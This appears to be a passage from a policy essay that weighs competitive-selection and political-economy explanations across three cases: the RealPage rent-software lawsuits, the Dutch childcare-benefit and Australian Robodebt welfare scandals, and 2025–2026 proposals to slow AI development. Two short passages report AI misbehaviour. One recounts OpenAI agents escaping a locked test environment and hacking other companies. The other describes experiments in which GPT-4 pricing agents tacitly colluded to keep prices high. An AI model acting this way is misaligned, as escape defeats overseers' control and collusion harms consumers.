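The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and later added six large landlords to the case. They alleged that landlords used the software to align rents instead of competing. They also accused RealPage of illegally protecting a monopoly, because its large pool of private data and its contract terms made it hard for other software companies to compete (Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*).

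RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and it may train its models only on data at least twelve months old. It must also remove the features that limited rent cuts and accept a monitor for three years. Several landlords have settled too, including Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager. No court has decided whether the rent-setting arrangement broke the law.

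Tenants brought their own lawsuits, which ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million. A Tennessee court had approved the settlements by mid-October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law does not deal adequately with such arrangements, and legislators have begun to pass new laws. San Francisco passed the first city ban in 2024. Seattle followed in 2025 with a fine of $7,500 each time a landlord uses such a service to price a flat (Shelterforce, 2025). New York's statewide ban took effect in December 2025 and California's in January 2026. RealPage is challenging New York's ban in court. Plaintiffs have begun to sue landlords under the local rules, which may make liability easier to prove than antitrust law does (Morgan Lewis, *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under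 New State and Local Laws*, 2026).

### How much rents rose

Software can raise rents by coordinating landlords or by helping each one react faster when demand grows. Calder-Wang and Kim tried to separate these effects with data on about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged less than owners of comparable buildings and filled more flats. In the recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies. The lower rents in the recession are good evidence that the software helped landlords react faster, which can benefit tenants.

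The researchers then compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Faster reactions alone would have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction, but rising costs could also explain the pattern. So Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of renters' choices in ten cities and tested whether landlords set rents as if to maximise their own profits or the joint profit of a group. For 2009 to 2017, joint profit maximisation was the better fit for landlords who used the same program. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. They never saw the software's code and say their results are not forensic evidence of price fixing.

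| Estimate | Extra monthly rent per flat | Who is assumed to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, 2019 | $25 | users of the same program |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, 2019 | $53 | all RealPage's customers |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2023 | $70 | users of the same program |

The lowest figure is about 1.7 per cent of the average rent in the ten cities, and the Council puts its own at 4 per cent. The Council assumed that landlords coordinated, without testing for it, and calculated the cost using a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates of how renters respond, which they have since revised (Council of Economic Advisers). Both calculations may be too low because they leave out landlords without the software, who could also raise their rents once their competitors had done so.

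The Council's national total for 2023 was $3.8 billion. Calder-Wang and Kim's lowest estimate is $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month on 4.2 million flats comes to about $1.3 billion. Even at that rate, the tenants' settlements would cover less than four months of the seven-year claim period.

In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and two other sceptics give a reason to expect a small effect. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. They point out that about 94 per cent of American flats are occupied, so a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to neighbours and gains little by agreeing rents with them. They also argue that sharing vacancy data can make landlords compete harder, so the settlement may raise rents. High occupancy would explain why the increase might be nearer 1.5 per cent than the 10 per cent or more typical of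 cartels, but it does not show that there was no increase. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are now testing whether better information alone could account for the higher rents.

### Programs that learn not to undercut

Prices can also rise when each seller has its own program and nobody shares data. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 by simulating a market in which sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps updating its estimate of what each one earns. The programs learned to charge more than competing firms would. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds and then gradually raised them again. But the programs had to train for a very long time, and a competitor could exploit them.

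Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each copy set prices for one firm, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. It could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and it wrote notes to itself for the next round. The copies had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices.

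The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. In one, they told the models not to take actions that undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged the models to explore and reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability prompt led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Models given the profitability prompt already had the information that lower prices sell more, so the reminder in the other prompt drew attention to that information rather than adding it.

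The models' notes suggested a fear of price wars. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The replacement also erased the model's other notes, which could have affected prices, but that alone cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. The main result also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

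*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Only the prompt about profitability raised average prices above the competitive level. Garra then tried three remedies, with seven runs for each prompt. The competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Adding a third seller lowers the competitive price to 1.38.

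| Remedy | Average price, profitability prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Hidden penalty for persistently high prices | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 |

The third seller had the largest effect, even though it set its prices at random around the old competitive level without trying to undercut anyone. With the profitability prompt, prices fell by about 0.4, much more than the 0.09 fall in the competitive price. This suggests that an independent seller disrupts coordination as well as adding ordinary competition. Garra did not test a third seller run by the same language model, which might have learned to keep prices high with the other two.

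Researchers disagree about how similar the programs must be to keep prices high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two identical, patient models settled on almost the same high price. Doane and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that coordination collapses when firms differ modestly in patience, data or software. But Fish and colleagues found high prices even when the two firms used different pricing agents.

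Evidence from real markets is scarce. The best-known study, by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, concerns German petrol stations. Where two stations competed and both adopted pricing software, margins rose by about 28 per cent. Stations without a local competitor did not raise their prices after adopting it, so the increase probably came from weaker competition rather than better forecasts.

### Did competition force landlords to adopt it?

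A defender of competitive selection could reply that landlords had to adopt the software because those who did earned more. By 2019 landlords used such programs in about a quarter of the buildings in Calder-Wang and Kim's data, and all of the 20 largest management companies had adopted one. About 96 per cent of RealPage's customers renewed each year. They may have stayed partly because switching is disruptive, but many probably found RealPage's software profitable.

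Some of that profit came from filling flats faster in a recession, which landlords can do without coordinating. Competition could therefore have led landlords to adopt the software for this harmless reason, and high rents could have followed once enough of them used the same program. This is the most plausible part of the reply.

Competition does not explain why landlords would keep rents high after adopting the software. A landlord who charges less than the group gains tenants, and one who never joins benefits when the others raise their rents. Three-quarters of the buildings did not use the software in 2019. If RealPage did make its recommendations hard to reject, one likely reason is that some landlords would have earned more by charging less than it recommended. The company may also have thought its forecasts were better than a manager's guess.

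The data cannot show whether careful landlords were driven out, because Calder-Wang and Kim know only which company managed each building in 2019. If a company without the software had lost a building in 2012 to one that used it (a selection effect), the records would look the same as if the original manager had adopted the software (an incentive effect).

### The five questions

More rivals should reduce this harm, provided they set prices independently. Ownership of apartment buildings is already widely dispersed. The standard index of concentration adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, and the Justice Department considers anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. Owners score below 80 in the ten cities, while pricing software scores nearly 3,000 in Seattle, so counting landlords would miss the problem. New landlords tend to bring new flats, which lower rents regardless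 of how prices are set, so moving existing buildings to different software would be a better test. RealPage's purchase of its main competitor in 2017 might have tested the reverse. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents, but the two programs were still running separately when the study's data ended.

Landlords had considerable discretion, since they could reject recommendations or choose not to use the software. Their employees had less if each rejection required a written reason. RealPage also had discretion because, after the 2017 purchase, it supplied more than 95 per cent of the landlords who used such software.

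If one landlord leaves the system and charges less, nobody else can step in and overcharge its tenants. If a software company leaves the market, a competitor is more likely to take its place. Yardi, a smaller competitor, already sells a similar product and has faced lawsuits of its own, which is a reason for laws to restrict the practice rather than a single company.

Landlords gain from coordinated rents at tenants' expense, so they have no reason to want a common rule. RealPage's lawsuit against New York is consistent with this. The example of rent-setting software supports the political-economy explanation, especially the version that blames monopoly, more than it supports competitive selection.

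Lawsuits and bans have changed what the software may do. Local Progress' *A Year of Local Action for Renters* credits local officials' campaigns with preparing the way for California's law. These laws are common rules, but unlike a limit on an AI race, they restore competition instead of restraining it. Nobody has yet shown that the laws lower rents. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) notes that asking rents rose by 7.3 per cent in a year in New York City and 16.9 per cent in San Francisco despite the bans. But New York's metropolitan area has a shortage of more than 400,000 homes, and the article does not estimate what rents would have been without the bans. Comparing buildings that had to give up the software with similar buildings nearby that never used it would be more informative.

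## Fraud-detection algorithms in welfare agencies

A parent who claims childcare benefit has to deal with the one agency that pays it, whereas a tenant can at least look for a landlord who doesn't use rent-setting software. Because such an agency has no competitors, market competition cannot be the direct cause when it harms people with an algorithm, as Dutch and Australian agencies did on a large scale in the 2010s. Defenders of competitive selection have to look instead for rivalry among software suppliers, governments or politicians.

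### How the Dutch system scored parents

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. It covers up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for low-income families and a third for high-income families. The tax authorities pay in advance and work out the exact amount later, so parents may have to return some of the money.

In 2013 the authorities adopted a "risk classification model", which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes. Its developers compared past applications that had turned out to be correct with those that had turned out to be incorrect, and derived several dozen risk factors. An application received points for each factor it matched. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official, who could label the parent a fraudster but could not see why the score was high. Payments to the selected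 parents stopped immediately.

One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreign parents received higher risk scores, though the government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Officials also searched by nationality without the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

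A model trained on past checks can rate a group as riskier because officials suspected that group and checked it more often. Suppose 5 per cent of applications from both foreign and Dutch applicants contain a mistake, but officials check 40 per cent of the foreign applicants and 10 per cent of the Dutch ones. For every 1,000 applications from each group, they will find 20 mistakes by foreign applicants and 5 by Dutch applicants. If the unchecked applications count as correct, foreign applicants will look four times as risky. Nobody has shown how far this happened in the Dutch model. However, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as others to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). That figure covers every kind of check, so it does not isolate the model's effect.

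### What a small mistake cost

The repayment rules did more damage than the score itself. The authorities could reclaim the whole benefit over a missing signature, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share. Suppose a low-income family had childcare costs of €12,000 a year, received €11,520 and had to pay the other €480 itself. If it paid €100 too little, it would owe the state the full €11,520. A high-income family that made the same mistake would owe about €4,000, because it had received less.

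If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their homes, and others fell ill or divorced.

The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their new fraud-detection methods. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive, since a false accusation brought in as much money as a true one.

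### The findings and the unfinished compensation

In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax authorities' use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. That December a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000.

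By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to the Dutch lower house. Only about €1.7 billion of this was basic compensation for parents, who received €40,400 on average. The rest included debt relief, payments to children and the cost of running the operation.

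Parents can also claim for further losses, such as a lost house or business. The Council of State (Raad van State), the country's highest administrative court, reports in *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) that about 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision on such claims. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. One foundation that handles many of the claims settles about 300 a month and would need to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

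The number of genuine victims is disputed. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the minister responsible rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete. She argued that incomplete postal records could not show who was a victim, and refused to reassess anyone. The total may still grow, because on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have since raised the ruling in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

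### Robodebt needed only division

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, did similar harm without any machine learning. It looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each recipient's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging attributes $1,000 of income to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those without work, so the person receives a demand for repayment.

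The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that more than $750 million was wrongly recovered. As in the Netherlands, the agency demanded repayment on the basis of a crude signal and left people to prove their innocence.

Senior figures were warned early. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a document that mentioned that the law might need to change before averaging was used. The proposal later sent to cabinet left out the averaging and the legal problem, and a royal commission found it misleading, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

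### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its Smart Check model flagged social assistance applications for closer review. The aim was not to catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by the newspaper Trouw, MIT Technology Review and the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports.

Smart Check used 15 data points, none of them a sensitive trait such as nationality. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* calls it an "explainable boosting machine". This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so an official can see what raised a score. The Municipality of Amsterdam trained Smart Check on past cases and had an employee check its results.

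In early tests, the Smart Check model was biased against migrants and men. The developers gave some of the past cases more weight to correct this, but when they tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023, it was biased against Dutch nationals and women. Reweighting can even out a model's errors in old data, but new applicants may differ from old ones, and correcting for nationality can make the errors less even between men and women. The city concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective and dropped it.

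Amsterdam dropped the model, as it had promised to do if the model did not prove better for residents. Stopping did not put the city at a disadvantage to any rival. But the case is also evidence against explaining biased algorithms by bad motives alone, since Amsterdam had good motives and published its methods. Dropping the model did not remove the bias in the city's welfare checks, because employees went back to choosing whom to investigate, and the model had learned from their earlier choices.

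### Who could say no

A political-economy writer would start with the claimants, who needed the money, could not apply elsewhere and often could not find out what they had to disprove. AI Now's researchers see the same lack of choice wherever public agencies use AI to judge people. But officials and ministers could have reclaimed only the missing €100, asked Parliament to change the law or acted on the warnings they received. In McKeown's terms, this makes the harm an avoidable injustice, if not a deliberate one.

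No company owned the Dutch model or collected the repayments, so the versions of this explanation that blame monopoly or capital account for little of what happened. The version based on racial hierarchy fits better. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, traces how ideas about race and gender became part of Dutch welfare practice. Its example is a Rotterdam fraud model that singled out migrant mothers in poor districts. The paper argues that anyone who had studied the model's categories could have found the bias before the city used it.

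Robodebt and the Dutch fraud-detection scheme had a financial aim in common. Robodebt began as a budget measure to recover overpayments, and Dutch fraud detection had to pay for itself. Governments wanted the money because of austerity, and they could demand it for years on poor evidence because claimants had little power to resist. Suspicion of migrants cannot explain Robodebt, which averaged people's incomes whatever their nationality, but nationality helps to explain which Dutch parents suffered most.

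### Where competition might come in

One selection-based reply is that suppliers compete for government contracts by promising large savings, so a supplier that admits its model makes many mistakes will lose. This may be true in Rotterdam, where the consultancy Accenture built the first version of the fraud model, but it explains almost nothing about the two larger scandals. The Dutch tax authority set its own risk criteria, according to a Politico article in the AI Incident Database, and *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that Robodebt was a government department's own idea.

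Governments also compete to attract companies and wealthy residents, which can make them reluctant to raise taxes and eager to save on benefits. That pressure might explain a tight budget, but it does not explain reclaiming €11,520 in benefits because of €100, and not all other countries under the same pressure did so.

Competition for votes is a more plausible explanation, though the evidence for it is mixed. In April 2013 Dutch television reported that criminals had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits, and politicians demanded tougher checks. Frans Weekers, the junior minister responsible, survived a vote of no confidence. But he resigned the following January, after an anti-fraud measure had delayed payments to thousands of honest claimants. So ministers could get into trouble for harshness as well as for leniency. Voters did not much punish Prime Minister Mark Rutte's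 party for the larger scandal. It won the election two months after the cabinet resigned, and gained a seat. A more patient approach to fraud might not have lost it many votes either.

The pressure to recover money explains the most. A fraud team that accused fewer parents would have brought in less and might have lost its budget to another programme. If so, this was a form of selection inside government, and it would have affected well-meaning officials too. We could test this by checking whether teams that recovered little money lost staff. But the government had chosen recovered money as the measure of success, and could have counted correct decisions instead. As at Uber, people lower down were responding to pressure created by those in power.

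### What ended the harm

Legal challenges did little at first. The Dutch Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. In Australia, tribunals ruled against income averaging many times, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each decision settled only one person's debt. The government stopped raising debts by averaging alone in November 2019, when a Federal Court case was about to establish that the method was unlawful. The royal commission helped explain the harm, but it began almost three years later, too late to end it.

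In the Netherlands, the lawyer Eva González Pérez began fighting for parents at one childcare agency in 2014. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws then publicised the affair, and members of parliament kept asking for documents that officials were slow to hand over. The parents needed a lawyer to gather their cases, reporters to show that the cases formed a pattern, and a parliament that could remove the ministers.

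This history suggests that claimants need power before a scandal, not only afterwards. The law could require an agency to give reasons for an accusation and prove a debt before collecting it, and a ruling against the agency's method could apply to everyone affected. Amnesty recommends a ban on self-learning algorithms in public decisions that affect people's rights. That ban would have covered the Dutch model but not Robodebt, which was not self-learning, whereas a duty to prove debts before collecting them would have covered both.

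Legal rights are also effective only if an agency can honour them. By the end of 2025, judges had set the Dutch compensation agency 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 of them. The Council of State found that fines did not make the agency faster, so it has set the penalty for late decisions on claims for further losses at zero until June 2027.

### The five questions

The agencies had no rivals, so market competition between them is ruled out as a necessary cause of the harm. Their lack of rivals does not show that more agencies would have helped, unless claimants could choose between them.

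Ministers and senior officials had ample discretion, and Amsterdam showed that a public body could abandon a fraud model and keep operating. Officials who reviewed the Dutch applications had less discretion because they could not see the reasons for a score and worked under targets that others had set.

Nobody else raised Robodebt debts after the government stopped, because only the state could demand that money. Other Dutch agencies used similar methods, but not as replacements. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes discriminatory fraud detection in the Dutch student-grant system.

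Public agencies have no owners, so the nearest equivalents are the ministers who took credit for savings and the taxpayers who were meant to benefit. The schemes seemed to save money for years, but taxpayers eventually lost heavily. The prospect of those losses did not restrain the people in charge, many of whom had left their posts by the time the losses came.

The outcome changed when claimants gained allies who could compel the state to answer. Neither country relied on an agreement between competing agencies or governments, or had to wait for others to act. Welfare fraud detection therefore supports the political-economy explanation more clearly than any of the corporate cases, although the state held the power here rather than a company.

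## Slowing AI development or dispersing corporate power: the proposals of 2025 and 2026

Unlike the agencies that Dutch and Australian claimants needed allies to challenge, frontier AI companies have rivals, and a company that gave way to its critics might fall behind one that did not. Reformers who worry mainly about competition therefore want limits that slow every company at once. Those who worry mainly about corporate power want to take resources and decisions away from the largest companies. The two programmes can obstruct each other, because a limit agreed among rivals may protect them from newcomers, and breaking up a company may create more competitors.

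### Four proposals to slow the race

| Proposal | What it asks for | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | Nobody | Nobody |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Safety controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies, voluntarily | Nobody |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | A law that can delay or block frontier models | Frontier AI companies, if legislators adopt it | A government agency |
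| Altman and Brockman's limits, November 2026 | Limits on how far AI may surpass people | Companies that agree to them | Nobody named |

By 29 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. One such tool would be a reliable way to check that a rival had not secretly continued training.

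A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The statement doesn't limit anyone, so endorsing it required little of OpenAI.

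Amodei's plan goes much further. In September he had proposed outside evaluators inside each company, joint control of the pace of AI by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes what most of them would involve:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally.
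- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- An agency would stop models that passed a threshold of ability without matching safeguards.

The remaining part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for this work. If it trained three such models, the waits would total six to nine months, although its researchers could keep using older models during them.

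Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, because thresholds reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that they also spare chipmakers and cloud companies a direct loss of sales. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise the limits only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. As a measure, they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a score of eight means that predicting the next word is as hard for the model as choosing among eight equally likely words.

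A limit on perplexity would be easy to state but incomplete. Companies teach models many skills after the stage of training that perplexity measures, so a model could become more dangerous while its score stayed the same. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if companies adopt fixed thresholds, but Altman and Brockman specified neither a role for government nor an enforcer. If the competitive-selection explanation is right, such an agreement should fail as soon as one company expects another to break it.

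### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, create an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary but "morally binding".

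The Accord sets no penalties and does not mention how fast companies may develop AI. It leaves open whether Congress should later turn the four steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed rapidly expanding data centres despite local concerns (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

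Gan applied his model of three racing labs to the Accord. In the model, a lab's hurdle for accepting delay is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the discount rate, κ is the reward for arriving early and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The hurdle does not depend on safety spending, so the Accord leaves it at about 8.3 per cent a month, and a lab that passes every audit still gains as much as before by speeding up.

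Gan then supposed that the audits made every lab spend more of its computing power on safety research.

| Share spent on safety | Share spent on capability when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Labs respond to extra safety research by developing AI faster, because the research makes speed less dangerous. Raising the share of spending that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points, while a speed rule that applies to all labs lowers it by about 69 points without any extra safety spending. Even if such a rule could delay AI by no more than 12 months, it would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47 per cent.

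The labs' response at 25 per cent is probably exaggerated. In that row, safety and capability research together use all the computing power and leave none for customers. The model omits the lost revenue, which no real company could ignore. It also omits the most direct benefit of an audit, that the auditor might discover a dangerous AI model and persuade the company not to use it. The result about incentives is still hard to dispute, because nothing in the Accord makes coming first less valuable.

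### Proposals to disperse power

Brennan and colleagues at AI Now want laws that do not depend on companies' good intentions. Their programme includes bans on the most harmful uses of AI, duties that begin while a system is still in development, and outside assessment of its safety. They also urge campaigners to organise around jobs, household bills and data centres, where people already feel AI's effects. These aims are quite different from slowing the most advanced models. For example, a ban on using AI to set wages would protect workers regardless of how quickly new models were developed.

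Antitrust action could weaken the companies directly, but American courts have been reluctant to break them up. A judge refused to make Google sell Chrome. In November 2025, another judge ruled that Meta did not hold an illegal monopoly, so the government could not, for now, force it to give up Instagram and WhatsApp.

Structural separation would be a more general remedy. It forbids a company that controls an essential service from competing with the customers who need it. In 1906, Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway could favour its own coal over a rival's. A similar rule for AI could bar Amazon, Google and Microsoft from owning companies that train frontier models on their clouds. The United States has no such rule.

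Governments could also become an alternative supplier of computing power and models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but made the project depend on later funding. New York's Empire AI, which provides computing power to universities, has commitments of roughly $500 million, less than a thousandth of the $700 billion in capital spending on AI that Butterick cites for 2026. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a public supercomputer. Apertus showed that a public body could build a usable model and publish the data and code, but it was well behind the best commercial models.

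Workers have won more than antitrust lawyers have, mainly where they can stop production. Besides the Hollywood unions, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and later ratified a contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports until 2030. The dockworkers had leverage because shipping companies cannot easily send cargo for New York through another country. Workers without such leverage need legislation, which has been harder to get. In 2025 California's legislature voted to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but the governor vetoed the bill.

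Local campaigns against data centres have had mixed results. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a proposed large data centre, a step that would have given the site access to city water. The developer redesigned the cooling system to use less water and kept pursuing the project outside the city limits. Competitive selection would predict this, since one council's refusal does not bind other councils.

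Voters can also act at the state level. In November 2025 Georgians, whose electricity bills had risen sharply, voted out two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices. A year later, according to Parekh, candidates who had promised tougher rules on data centres won elections for governor in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. A statewide rule would leave developers fewer places to build, although they could still move to another state.

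### When safety coordination looks like a cartel

Rival companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Public safety may not count as such a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable.

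The Accord's signatories plan to "meet regularly to establish standards", which could raise antitrust concerns. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, on which the Justice Department has published guidance, offers some protection. According to Gan, the Act applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and the development of standards. Those that notify the government also pay only actual damages, rather than triple, if they lose a lawsuit.

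The Act would probably not protect a private meeting of six AI companies. For technical standards, it shields the organisation that writes them, not the companies that take part, and the organisation must be open to everyone with a stake in the result. A joint research project might qualify, but an agreement only to do less research fits the Act poorly. In December 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

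The car industry shows why antitrust enforcers are suspicious of agreements between competitors, and how that suspicion can be a problem. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. If the government was right, an agreement to slow research had kept a safety technology off the market. Fifty years later the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to cut emissions by more than federal rules required. It dropped the case within months, but the investigation could have deterred other companies from making similar agreements.

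Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that a company should not risk triple damages for joining an agreement that makes everyone safer. A narrow exemption could cover agreements on safety tests and the pace of research, but not on prices, wages or the division of customers. Gan's model supports treating the two kinds of agreement differently, though he says it does not prove that an exemption would be harmless.

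A common slowdown risks preserving the labs' current ranking. If every lab delays by a year, the leader keeps its lead and has more time to sign up customers. Companies outside the agreement would have no say in its terms. In Gan's model, each member could also gain by secretly speeding up, so an exemption would allow an agreement but would not make it last.

Government supervision could reduce both problems. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government approve and supervise voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

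A law that directly set the pace of AI development would be safer still, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Antitrust law also allows rivals to lobby together for such a law. The Staffordshire potters did this when they petitioned for a law on child labour.

### Six labs instead of three

Breaking up the leading companies would disperse power, but it could speed up the race. The example below is calculated from Gan's model, with κ fixed at 0.075 and the discount rate at 0.25 per cent a month. A lab with a higher hurdle is less willing to slow down.

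| Labs | Prize share (π) | Hurdle (per month) |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.50 | 8.3% |
| Six | 0.50 | 20.3% |
| Six | 0.33 | 14.0% |
| Six | 0.18 | 8.3% |
| Six | 0.10 | 5.3% |

With six labs, the hurdle is 1.5 + 37.5π per cent, where π is the prize share. It falls below the original 8.3 per cent only if the prize share drops from 0.5 to below about 0.18.

Splitting the labs would not achieve this by itself. In the original example, the prize for winning is worth three times as much as one lab's ordinary business. If there were six labs, each with an ordinary business worth as much as before, the prize share would fall to a third, but the hurdle would still rise to 14 per cent. To calm the race, the prize would have to shrink to about 1.3 times the value of one lab's business. If the split instead halved each lab's ordinary business, the prize share would stay at 0.5 and the hurdle would rise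 to about 20 per cent.

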